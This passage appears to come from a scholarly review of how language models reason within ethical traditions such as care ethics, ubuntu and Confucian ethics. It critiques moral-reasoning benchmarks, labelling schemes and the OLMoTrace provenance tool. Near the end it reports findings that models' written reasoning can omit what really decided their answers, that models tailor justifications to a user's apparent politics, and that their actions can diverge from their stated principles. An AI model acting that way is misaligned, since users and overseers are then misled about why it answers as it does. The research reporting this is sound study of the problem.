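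Many languages have no settled written form, and colonial governments pushed others out of schools and courts, which is one reason so little digital text exists in them. Smart and colleagues warn against treating the collection of more material as a purely technical job, and they worry about companies that gather it without consent or local control. For ubuntu, the most useful additions might be recordings of elders settling disputes, but the families involved may not want a software company to have them.

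## Experiments that ask a model to reason within a named tradition

Counting training text can show that a tradition is scarce, but not what a model can do with the little it has seen. Researchers test this by naming a tradition and examining the model's answers. Some put the name in the prompt, some attach it to the outcomes a model has to rate, and others train a model to answer as an adherent would. The most careful of these experiments covers only Western theories and leaves out care ethics. Those that include care ethics mostly measure something other than reasoning.

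### Five theories and 150 cases

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored models on the reasons they gave for their decisions. Its MoReBench-Theory part has 150 cases, 30 for each of five theories. Three of these are Kant's deontology, Aristotle's virtue ethics and Bentham's act utilitarianism, which judges individual acts rather than general rules. The other two derive morality from agreement. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to David Gauthier's contractarianism, morality consists of the rules that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain. MoReBench-Theory does not include care ethics, ubuntu or Confucian ethics.

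For each case, a specialist in moral philosophy listed at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning within the theory should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 to +3. The model received a paragraph defining the theory, then the case, and had to give its reasoning and a decision. A second language model judged whether the answer met each criterion, and on a test sample it agreed with a human expert about as well as another expert did. The score, which has a maximum of 100, is roughly the share of the total weight that an answer earns by including the desirable features and avoiding the listed faults.

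Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models write out their working, called a thinking trace, before they answer. The table gives average scores for the traces and the final answers.

| Theory | Thinking trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
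| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

In the traces, the models did significantly better on deontology and utilitarianism than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. The models were told which theory to use, so the test measures how well they carry out that instruction. Chiu and colleagues call the difference partiality, but a model could be good at utilitarian reasoning without favouring utilitarian conclusions.

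They tentatively offer two explanations. Deontology and utilitarianism may be more common in academic writing, or post-training may favour these theories because people who compare a model's answers may apply them indirectly when explaining which answer they prefer. The first explanation fits the low score for Gauthier, who is far less famous than Kant or Bentham. It fits virtue ethics less well, since that theory has a large literature of its own. The gap between virtue ethics and deontology also shrinks from 7.9 points in the traces to 3.9 in the final answers. If the problem were too little training text about Aristotle, the answers should have suffered as much as the traces.

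A more basic difficulty is that each theory has its own 30 cases and its own lists of criteria. Unusually hard cases or strict criteria would lower every model's score on that theory. The significance test does not rule this out. Its degrees of freedom (*F*(4, 52) = 19.71) match a comparison of five averages for each of 14 models, so it shows that the models tend to score low on the same parts of the benchmark, but not whether the theory or the choice of cases is responsible. Running the same cases under all five theories would remove part of the problem.

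The definitions may also affect the results. Kant's includes duties to obey the law, improve one's character and promote other people's happiness, so a sensible answer based on no particular theory would probably meet many of the Kantian criteria. Gauthier's requires the model to imagine a bargain between people who care nothing for each other, which people don't normally do when they give advice.

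Scores also vary more between individual models than between theories. In the final answers, GPT-5's averages for the five theories are within about 5 points of each other, while those of Claude Opus 4.1 range from 55.6 for contractarianism to 73.2 for deontology. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 27.9 for its virtue-ethics traces but 74.6 for its final answers. Developers of closed models tend to release summaries of the traces, so some of the missing reasoning may have been in the parts that Google did not release.

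Chiu and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning affects its decision. In 30 cases they replaced the model's trace with reasoning written by a human expert. When the expert argued for the other action, the three models tested switched to it in 81 to 92 per cent of trials. When the expert argued for the action the model had already chosen, it switched in at most 10 per cent. Models that follow supplied reasoning this readily might also follow a good Confucian argument if given one. Producing such an argument is harder, and a study of traditions that are scarce in training data would have to test the two abilities separately.

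### Does a care ethics prompt help?

Care ethics appears in the experiments of Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave 12 open models, with 3 to 123 billion parameters, moral questions with two possible answers, and varied the instructions on how to reason. Some prompts combined one of eight ethical theories with one of four frameworks for describing people's values, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, which sorts values into ten kinds, including benevolence, achievement and tradition. The eight theories did not include ubuntu or Confucian ethics, and Chakraborty and colleagues list the lack of non-Western frameworks among the study's limitations.

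The researchers first tried all 32 combinations on two of the models. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, 62.73 per cent, so they used this combination for the rest of the study. But the differences were small. Schwartz's values with utilitarianism scored 62.40, and the worst combination scored 59.06. Averaged over the four value frameworks, care ethics scored 61.15, slightly below utilitarianism at 61.20 and deontology at 61.56. When the prompt paired it with Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, care ethics ranked sixth of the eight theories.

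Across all 12 models, the Schwartz-and-care prompt raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points over a prompt that asked only for a verdict. A prompt that asked for reasons but named no theory raised it by 3.6 points, so almost all of the benefit seems to come from having the model write something before it decides. A third prompt, which told the model to work from first principles, raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

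The next table breaks this down by dataset. Each percentage is the mean of the 12 accuracies that Chakraborty and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Test cases | Verdict only | Reasons, no theory | Schwartz and care | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 18,387 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral (English) | 582 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT | 148 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
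| ETHICS (deontology) | 3,536 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

The care prompt did slightly better than plain reasoning on three datasets and worse on the fourth, where it lowered the accuracy of 8 of the 12 models. The labels in that dataset follow rules and duties. A care ethicist ought to disagree with some of them, so the drop could mean that the prompt did lead models to reason from care ethics.

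The gains are no easier to interpret, because accuracy here means agreement with labels that do not come from care ethics. In Value Kaleidoscope, for instance, the model must decide whether a given value supports or opposes an action, and GPT-4 produced the labels, with human checks. In one item, the action is rejecting a job offer at the last minute, the value is the right to work, and the correct label is "support". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got this wrong when it reasoned without a theory, on the grounds that a late refusal might breach an implied contract with the employer.

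With the care prompt, the same model got the item right. It concluded that the refusal showed the person's "prioritization of autonomy and relational care". But the refusal doesn't clearly show care for anyone. The model mentions concern for colleagues and the hiring team, but a late refusal lets those people down. A care ethicist would probably ask what they needed now and whether the applicant could make things easier for them. The model's answer still counted as correct because the scoring depends only on the label.

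Chakraborty and colleagues also describe a case in which the care prompt changed a right answer to a wrong one. They suggest that the model applied abstract norms too rigidly and neglected the practical and interpersonal side of the situation, which is much the same criticism that care ethicists have made of other moral theories.

Prompts of this kind may contain too little care ethics. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods, uses the same combination and prints its wording. The model first analyses the case using Schwartz's ten values, then imagines that it believes in care ethics and checks whether this second analysis agrees with its first choice. The prompt describes care ethics in one sentence about "empathy, relationships, and contextual responsibility". This leaves out dependence and the carer's duty to find out whether the help worked, so a model could follow the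 description by being generally nice.

### Rating the caring outcome

In *The Morality of Probability* (2025), six American and Chinese models rated possible outcomes of 18 dilemmas, with the outcomes representing different ethical frameworks. The models gave the highest moral ratings to the outcomes that represented care and virtue. Models from the two countries agreed on this, though one might have expected their developers to instil different values.

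However, ratings like these depend heavily on how someone words the options. Suppose a model rates three endings to the story of the stolen sheep. In the first, the son stays with his father and helps him return the animal. In the second, the son reports his father because the law requires it, and in the third, he does whatever benefits the most people. Plenty of readers who have never heard of Noddings would prefer the first ending because it sounds kind and harms nobody. In a better test, the caring option would have a serious drawback. For example, the son might spend the family's savings on his father's debts while the sheep's owner goes hungry. If a model still rated that option highest, its rating would suggest something closer to a commitment to care.

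The high rating for virtue also contrasts with MoReBench, where virtue ethics ranked near the bottom for thinking traces. The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. A person can admire courage and honesty without being good at reasoning within Aristotle's ethics, and the same may be true of a model.

### Editing a judgement and training a habit

Model editing aims to alter one thing a model has learned without retraining all of it, whereas prompting leaves the model unchanged. Researchers developed editing for facts, and a standard exercise is to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) offers a dataset for testing whether the same methods can change moral judgements under deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics.

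GPT-4 generated 30 general actions for each theory and then ten specific versions of each action, which gave more than 1,200 items. Each item pairs the usual judgement of an action with an unusual one that the edit is meant to substitute. In one care ethics item, the usual judgement is that "creating a special date list" shows "thoughtfulness", and the edit should make the model complete the sentence with "redundancy" instead. An edit succeeds if the new word becomes the model's most probable continuation. Other prompts reword the action or check that the edit hasn't changed related judgements.

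Ripa and Davies applied three editing methods and two kinds of fine-tuning (further training on examples) to GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. One editing method, ROME, changes the weights in a single layer. Another, IKE, leaves the weights unchanged and puts demonstrations of the new judgement in the prompt. They also tested ROME on Llama-2-7B, but kept that experiment smaller because larger models need more memory than they had.

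The design reveals little about care ethics, even if the edits work well. "Thoughtfulness" would fit virtue ethics just as well, and "redundancy" is barely a moral judgement. A model could learn to complete the sentence either way without reasoning about who needs what from whom.

Comparing success rates between the theories would also be risky, because the edits differ in kind. A deontology item relabels cheating in an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity", which reverses the verdict. A utilitarian item says that funding wildlife conservation protects "tourism" instead of "biodiversity", which replaces one good consequence with another. If the utilitarian edits succeeded more often, the reason might be that they involved a smaller change.

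*MoralReason* (2025) trains a model to decide in line with a chosen framework, then tests it on scenarios it has not seen. Earlier attempts to train moral decisions had mostly used simple strategic games. The paper uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own reasoning and decisions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, instead of having the model copy worked examples. It reports that the trained models applied their framework to the new scenarios.

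If this works for other frameworks too, a developer could make up for a tradition's small share of the corpus in post-training. But the developer would need a reward, and so would have to decide which answers count as right. That is feasible for act utilitarianism, at least when the scenario states the consequences. In the case of the Confucian son, the developer would have to take a side in a dispute that specialists have not settled, and the training would then teach one reading of the *Analects* as if it were the whole tradition.

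Chakraborty and colleagues tried a cheaper kind of training, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned from moral reasoning written by two much larger models. Its accuracy rose on all three datasets, with both the care prompt and the first-principles prompt. However, the small model learns care ethics as the larger models present it, so if they treat it as a general recommendation of empathy, the small model will too. The researchers concede that the larger models' reasoning may lack philosophical depth.

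### Naming ubuntu

There is much less work on ubuntu. In 2024, *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* noted a lack of systematic comparisons between models on traditional dilemmas and newer ones about technology, and aimed to provide one. The models it tested are now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest, but its warning that biased output from one system can become training data for the next still applies. If models fill the web with superficial pages about ubuntu, later models will learn from those pages.

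For a project in the spring of 2026, students put five dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, once with no tradition mentioned and once with ubuntu named. They scored the answers on seven dimensions, including dignity, reciprocity and relational inclusion. When the prompt named ubuntu, DeepSeek scored 57 out of 70 and Claude 56, while GPT and Gemini each scored 32. The models differed most on reciprocity and relational inclusion.

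The gap of 24 or 25 points comes from only five dilemmas. If each carries equal marks, it is worth 14 points, so two evasive answers could account for nearly the whole gap. Models' answers also vary between runs, so repeating the test might change the ranking. One Chinese model is too little evidence to attribute DeepSeek's score to a more communal culture in China, especially when an American model scored only one point less.

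The seven dimensions have a further problem, which is that an answer can mention dignity and reciprocity without using either to reach a decision. Metz's principle would give a scorer a more definite test. In a dispute between neighbours, for example, the answer should favour a solution that restores shared identity and good-will, and put reconciliation ahead of retribution. A model that praised community and then recommended the harshest penalty would fail. The student project does suggest that naming ubuntu affects some models much more than others, and this would be worth testing with a few hundred dilemmas and scorers who know the tradition.

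### Approving, describing and reasoning

The claim that models reason differently within scarcer traditions conflates three abilities: approving of a tradition's values, describing the tradition, and reasoning within it. These experiments measure the abilities separately, if at all. In care ethics, a model shows the first if it gives the highest rating to the son who stands by his father, and the second if it can explain why Gilligan objected to Kohlberg's scale. To show the third, it has to take a new case, work out who depends on whom and what they need, and decide the case on that basis. A model with one of these abilities may lack the others.

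The best way to detect whether a model is reasoning within a tradition is to choose cases where the tradition reaches an uncomfortable conclusion. Noddings's early view that there is no duty to aid strangers would work well. If the sheep's owner lives far away and has never met the family, a model that reasons in her terms should conclude that the son owes him little, while a model that has only absorbed a friendly tone will probably tell the son to apologise and pay compensation. Most people would prefer that the son apologise and pay, so a test that rewards agreement with popular judgements would mark the answer based on Noddings's view wrong.

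The MoReBench method could be adapted to Confucian ethics fairly easily. A specialist might give +3 to an answer in which the son keeps remonstrating gently with his father, and −3 to one in which the son denounces him. Since specialists disagree about whether the son may also hide the theft, she could write two lists of criteria, one for each reading.

None of the experiments here asks a model to reason within care ethics, ubuntu or Confucian ethics. MoReBench shows that models can be noticeably worse at applying one Western theory than another, even when given a definition. A similar gap for the missing traditions is plausible, but its size and direction are unknown. Models might apply care ethics easily, for example, because they already often advise people about their families.

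## Which traditions models draw on when none is named

People who ask a chatbot about a parent or a friend rarely specify an ethical theory. To find out which traditions a model uses in these cases, researchers sort the reasons it gives in its answers. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023) describes an early attempt that went beyond Western theories. The researchers gave models an everyday dilemma and a list of moral values from each perspective, then asked them to suggest an action and choose the values that supported it. In most later studies, the models write their own explanations and a second model labels them.

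The results depend heavily on which labels are available, and duty or welfare can appear in an explanation even when neither had much effect on the verdict.

### Six languages and ten labels

The current version of *One Model, Many Morals*, which replaces a first version from September 2025, tests 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It uses four benchmarks. MoralExceptQA has 148 cases about breaking a rule, and ETHICS has more than 130,000 items in five parts, on common-sense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Both are originally in English. Chinese authors and annotators produced CMoralEval. The researchers machine-translated these three benchmarks into the other languages. For UniMoral, people in each language community supplied their own judgements, and the study uses 194 dilemmas per language. The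 models received every prompt in the target language and had to reason step by step before giving a verdict.

The analysis of ethical frameworks covers only the explanations of one model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B, which had the best average score. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rated how strongly each explanation was influenced by ten frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, ethical egoism, care ethics, social contract theory, rights-based ethics, moral relativism, divine command theory and natural law.

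Utilitarianism had the most weight in five of the six languages, with between 0.38 and 0.56 of the total. In Hindi, deontology led with 0.38. Care ethics was a steady second theme across the languages and had a substantial share in Hindi. Divine command theory never exceeded 0.03, even in Arabic. The Chinese explanations were spread over several frameworks, with no clear emphasis on harmony and the collective, although the researchers had read that Chinese culture emphasises both.

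A missing category would also produce a spread like that. The list has no entry for harmony, ritual or the duties that come with roles. If Qwen wrote in Chinese that a daughter should defer to her mother to keep peace in the family, Llama would have to classify the answer as a mix of care ethics, deontology and perhaps virtue ethics. The consistent presence of care ethics is hard to interpret for the same reason. The instructions describe it as concern with empathy, context and "maintaining relationships", which would also cover much of ubuntu and Confucian reasoning.

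The researchers checked Llama's labels against those of one expert, who read 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations but none in Chinese. On average, the expert's framework scores differed from Llama's by 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. These averages can understate disagreement, because most explanations draw on only a few of the ten frameworks and two labellers will agree on many zeros. If the ten scores had to add up to 1, which the instructions do not require, two labellers who put all the weight on different frameworks would differ by only 0.2 on average, and 0.14 would be a serious disagreement.

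### Prompts that name a theory

Utilitarianism's lead is weaker evidence of which tradition models use by default because many of the questions were not neutral. The paper prints one sample prompt for each part of ETHICS. The Hindi prompt for the utilitarian part tells the model it is an expert in utilitarian ethics and asks which of two options is better for overall well-being. The Chinese prompt for the deontology part explains that deontology is about duties and rules, and the Spanish prompt for the virtue part asks whether a character shows a trait according to virtue ethics.

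ETHICS makes up about three-quarters of the 26,382 English answers that the researchers collected from another model for the part of the paper on training data. If Qwen's explanations have a similar mix, many of the labels may record a theory that the prompt supplied. But the prompts also name deontology and virtue ethics, and neither came first outside Hindi, so this can't be the whole explanation. Separate results for each benchmark would help, especially for the common-sense part of ETHICS, where the prompt names no theory.

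### Agreement with people who speak the language

The table shows the leading framework in Qwen's explanations alongside the models' scores on UniMoral, where the correct answer for each language is the one most of its annotators chose. The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is similar to accuracy.

| Language | Leading framework (Qwen only) | Agreement with native judgements |
|---|---|---|
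| English | Utilitarianism | 0.75 |
| Spanish | Utilitarianism | 0.63 |
| Chinese | Utilitarianism | 0.62 |
| Russian | Utilitarianism | 0.57 |
| Arabic | Utilitarianism | 0.47 |
| Hindi | Deontology | 0.32 |

English prompts also scored highest on the benchmarks with English labels, as one would expect. Their lead on UniMoral is more informative because neither translation nor foreign labels can account for it. On the Chinese benchmark, Russian prompts scored highest, at 0.51, and English prompts slightly outscored Chinese ones.

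The Hindi score is so low that it probably reflects a more basic problem than moral outlook. On a balanced set of two-way choices, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33. The models may have misread the Hindi dilemmas, defaulted to one option or failed to answer in the required format. In the paper's example of one scenario in all six languages, the Hindi prompt produced no readable verdict.

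This affects how to interpret the result for Hindi, the one language in which deontology led. The researchers link that result to the importance of duty and community in South Asia. But Qwen's Hindi explanations were also shorter than its others, and short explanations are more likely to state a rule than to weigh the effects on several people. Qwen was the strongest of the 13 models, so it may have understood the Hindi better than the average score suggests. Even so, the shortness of its explanations is as plausible a cause as Indian ethics.

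The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas had filled in a moral foundations questionnaire, and the researchers also tested whether their scores predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict them in any of the six languages, and none of the foundations did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The few significant links in the other languages were inconsistent. Fairness, for instance, had a negative association in English and a positive one in Spanish.

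The paper concludes that the models are not adapting to each community's values. That may be true, but the test is weak. With 194 dilemmas per language, it would miss moderate effects. It also works only if each option has a consistent moral meaning across dilemmas. If the first option is caring in some dilemmas and selfish in others, there is no reason to expect a high Care score to correlate with choosing it.

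A larger analysis of the three translated benchmarks, with about 265,000 verdicts, counted moral words in the scenarios. In Chinese, English and Russian, words associated with Care and Fairness made a verdict of "permissible" more likely, while words associated with Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity made it less likely. So a Chinese scenario about family and elders tended to be treated like its English counterpart.

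### One answer, several theories

A single set of scores for a whole explanation doesn't show how the reasoning changes along the way. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tracked these changes by giving 1,200 scenarios to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and having each model reason in four steps. They kept words such as "duties" and "consequences" out of the instructions. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among MoReBench's five frameworks, which don't include care ethics, ubuntu or Confucian ethics.

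The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only 16 to 18 per cent of answers kept the same leading framework throughout. However, the top framework at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, where an even split would give each framework 20, so some of the changes could be noise in the scoring.

All three models moved to utilitarianism at the third step, when instructed to evaluate the situation from several perspectives. At the other three steps, GPT-5's explanations were mainly deontological, so the tradition a study attributes to it depends on which steps the study labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to consider several perspectives may lead models to weigh benefits against harms.

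Mixing frameworks is not necessarily a sign of confusion. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, Huang and colleagues first let the models reason freely, step by step, then restricted them to one framework at a time. The restriction lowered agreement with the benchmark labels from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. The labels come partly from theory-based exercises and partly from the judgements of ordinary people, who also combine duties, consequences and character when they argue about what someone should do.

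### Sorting trolley problems into two columns

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) covers only two theories. The researchers wrote 640 versions of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, which differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. After reading about 100 answers from various models, they drew up MoralLens, a scheme of eight consequentialist reasons, eight deontological reasons and an "Other" category. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the explanations of more than 50 models, and its labels agreed well with their own on a sample.

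Samway and colleagues' main measure runs from −1, when all of a model's reasons are deontological, to +1, when all are consequentialist, with more weight on reasons the labeller ranks as more relevant. The average was 0.05 when the models reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. They summarise this as deontological reasoning before the decision and consequentialist explanation after it. The direction of the difference is clear, but 0.05 is close to an even balance and slightly on the consequentialist side.

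The subject of the dilemma made a larger difference than the order. For choices between young and old people, the average before the decision was 0.36, because models often mentioned how long each person had left to live. For choices between men and women, it was −0.14, and models appealed to equality more often. Models also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size. A model's overall utilitarian score therefore depends on how many test cases involve age or groups of different sizes.

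Training also affected the reasons models gave. Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to deliberate at length with similar models without this training. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, even though they deliberate before answering. They also tested 12 versions of one model, Tülu, each trained from the same starting point on a different set of human or machine preferences. The versions' scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. All 12 share the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the preference data. A theory's share of a model's explanations is therefore a poor guide to its share of the pretraining corpus.

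MoralLens sorts reasons into consequentialist and deontological, which leaves no place for care ethics. It counts "Max Dependents", which means saving the person whom more people depend on, as consequentialist, and "Save the Vulnerable" as deontological. Gilligan and Noddings started from dependence and vulnerability, so a model that reasoned as they did would have its reasons divided between two theories they criticised. In one answer reproduced in the paper, a model choosing between an elderly woman and an elderly man considers which of them might have dependants or responsibilities, and the labeller recorded two consequentialist reasons.

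A Confucian reason could hardly arise in these cases, because everyone in front of the car is a stranger rather than, say, a father or teacher. If a model did appeal to such a role, the labeller would have to use "Other" or choose the nearest of the 16 reasons. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may miss care ethics, virtue ethics and non-Western traditions, and that many of the reasons could belong to either theory.

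*Where Paths Split* (2026) imposes the same choice on the model itself. Its standard prompt asks for a verdict and a one-sentence reason that must begin by naming either deontology or utilitarianism. If a model said that the son in the *Analects* should stay silent because the thief is his father, it would have to label that reason deontological or utilitarian. A researcher who counted the results would find no Confucian answers, regardless of what the model had learned.

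### When the thief is the witness's parent

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests dilemmas like the one in the *Analects* where a son reports his father for stealing a sheep. In its short cases, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The offence has one of four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member of the witness. In one of the milder cases, the culprit enters a shop through an open back door and takes some small goods. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,296 prompts in English. For each case, they had to say whether it is right to report the offence and whether people do report it, and to answer the question "Do you report it?"

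On average, the models answered that reporting is right in more than 90 per cent of cases and that they would report about as often. They predicted that people would report only around half the time. Closer relationships reduced reporting on all three questions, slightly for what is right and sharply for what people do. The explanations also differed by question. In the case of a best friend who breaks into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting is right and that personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act, but it predicted that loyalty would often keep people silent.

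The models' judgments of what is right match those of the governor who admired the son for testifying, though they predict that many people will stay silent like the fathers and sons whom Confucius describes. Confucius said that uprightness lies in that silence. A model that attributes family loyalty to emotional conflict therefore predicts the behaviour correctly but omits the Confucian justification for it. The researchers suggest that giving loyalty so little weight may be "culturally selective", and cite Kush Varshney's argument that alignment should take account of *viśeṣa-dharma*, an Indian concept of duty that depends on a person's situation.

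The yes-or-no format also excludes an answer that a Confucian, a care ethicist and an Aristotelian could all give, which is that the son should say nothing to the authorities but press his father to return the goods. That counts as not reporting, just as helping to hide the goods would. A "yes" might also cover a son who would try persuasion first. The cases range up to beatings that put someone in hospital, which many Confucians would probably report too, so an average over all the cases is weak evidence of how the models would judge the theft of a sheep.

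The wording of the third question raises another doubt. In the prompt, "someone" witnesses the offence and the culprit is, for example, "their parent", but the model is then asked "Do you report it?" Read literally, the culprit is another person's parent, and the model is a bystander with no tie to anyone involved. An impartial answer is then unsurprising, even from a model that gives weight to family duties. Asking the model to imagine that its own father is the thief would be a fairer test of whether its decisions ignore relationships.

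The pattern also varies with the model. The researchers tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and post-training. Depending on the version, the model judged reporting right in 58% to 99% of cases and predicted that people would report in 11% to 78%. One version predicted that people would report more often than it judged right.

To identify the values behind the answers, the researchers counted words from a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory. "Family" counts towards Loyalty, "duty" and "elders" towards Authority, and "piety" towards Sanctity, a category the researchers dropped because its words were so rare. The sentence "A son owes his family piety and has a duty to his elders" would therefore score two-thirds Authority and one-third Loyalty. Authority words were more common in answers that favoured reporting, so a Confucian defence of the son's silence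 would look mostly like an argument for reporting his father.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a classifier that assesses whole passages, and the patterns held. This addresses the concern that longer answers contain more moral words, but the classifier uses the same foundations, so it still has no category for filial devotion. Members of the research team also judged 80 of the cases and chose the foundations that applied. Their decisions about reporting matched the models' predictions of human behaviour fairly well. Their use of Loyalty also matched the models', with a correlation of about 0.7, but the correlation for Care was about −0.5. The dictionary tended to find fewer words about harm in the models' explanations when the people saw harm as a concern.

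*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which compares 14 models on 27 dilemmas, also found problems with family cases. The models' answers differed sharply from public opinion when a choice involved self-sacrifice or harm to a relative.

### What a label on an explanation can show

A label describes the justification a user reads, which matters regardless of what produced the verdict. In one ETHICS item, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. In *One Model, Many Morals*, the English and Russian answers both accept this excuse, but the English answer does so because the trainer's exhaustion is relevant, and the Russian because the break may show that the trainer is inefficient. A care ethicist would object to the Russian explanation because it treats the trainer's tiredness as a defect in her service.

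It is harder to establish whether the label also identifies what led to the verdict. In MoReBench, models abandoned their choices after researchers replaced their reasoning with an expert's, which shows that reasoning that comes first can influence a decision. But this doesn't show that the reasoning a model writes for itself normally has that effect. In earlier experiments by Miles Turpin and others, cited by both Samway and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, models' written reasoning left out what had determined their answers.

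Samway and colleagues found some indirect evidence that reasoning before a decision is more informative than an explanation after it. The reasons a model gave before deciding correlated much more strongly with how often it saved the larger group than the reasons it gave afterwards. Some of this correlation is almost automatic, because a model that mentions the number of lives will usually save more of them. More surprisingly, appeals to the equal value of every life also went with saving the larger group. MoralLens counts these appeals as deontological, so a deontological label does not imply that the decision disregarded numbers.

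Samway and colleagues also found that models that reasoned before deciding saved the larger group 79 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for models that decided first. Yet the models that decided first gave more consequentialist explanations. If the explanations reflected the real basis of the decisions, those models should have saved the larger group more often. The researchers suggest that the models decide from associations learned in training and then construct a justification. The prompts also differed slightly, because models asked for a "scratchpad" kept writing it first, so the researchers had to ask for "reasoning" instead when they wanted the decision first. That change could have affected the style of the explanations.

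Models also adjusted their moral justifications to the political identity suggested by the prompt in work by Gabriel Simmons, described in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models. If a model gives reasons about duty to a user who sounds traditional and reasons about harm to one who sounds secular, the ethical label assigned to its answers reflects the user as much as the model. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models may be presenting an idealised account of themselves.

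Some studies ask the model to act rather than to judge. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), an AI system discovers a secret between partners and must conceal or reveal it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which concerns healthcare decisions, cites two studies in which models' choices diverged from the positions they had stated. A model could therefore praise loyalty when asked about its principles and still reveal the secret.

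A more direct way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it refers to. If a model says that the son should stay silent because the thief is his father, a researcher can replace the father with a stranger and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the relationship probably wasn't the reason, even if the explanation sounded Confucian. To test for care ethics in the same way, a researcher could vary only whether the father depends on his son and see whether the advice changes, and in which direction.

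## Tracing model behaviour back to training data

Labelling Qwen's explanations as utilitarian doesn't show whether they come from utilitarian web pages, later training on people's preferences, or the wording of the prompt. To find out, a researcher has to connect the model's behaviour to its training data, which is possible only if the developer has published that data. Most of this work therefore uses OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with open training data.

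### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's whole training set for word-for-word matches with its answers. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that set contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

Suppose the model answers a question about the son and the stolen sheep in 458 tokens, the average length in Liu and colleagues' speed test. OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs verbatim in the training data. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the tool drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match. The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the tool looks up where the answer from that word onward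 would fall in that order and compares it with the entries on either side.

Almost every ordinary word occurs somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens, so these matches cover nearly the whole answer, and most of them are trivial. To find the unusual ones, OLMoTrace multiplies together the training-data frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. The phrase "what the son should do" has a fairly high product because its words are common, whereas "remonstrate gently with his father" has a much lower one. The number of matches kept is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer, which here gives 23 matches.

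The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and merges excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document higher if it shares many words, especially rare ones, with the question and answer.

The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. A human expert rated their relevance from 0 to 3 in a test on 98 conversations, which used slightly different settings from the final version. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43.

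### Why a match is not a cause

A document helped cause an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. OLMoTrace doesn't test this, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes. If the phrase "respect for his parents" occurs in 50,000 documents, OLMoTrace displays ten of them at random, and deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer. The answer may also contain the phrase only because the user's question did.

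OLMoTrace can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results, because every new name breaks a match. Moral arguments are even easier to reword than code. If a model learned from a translation of the *Mencius* that children should correct their parents tactfully, and gave the same advice in modern English, OLMoTrace would probably find no link.

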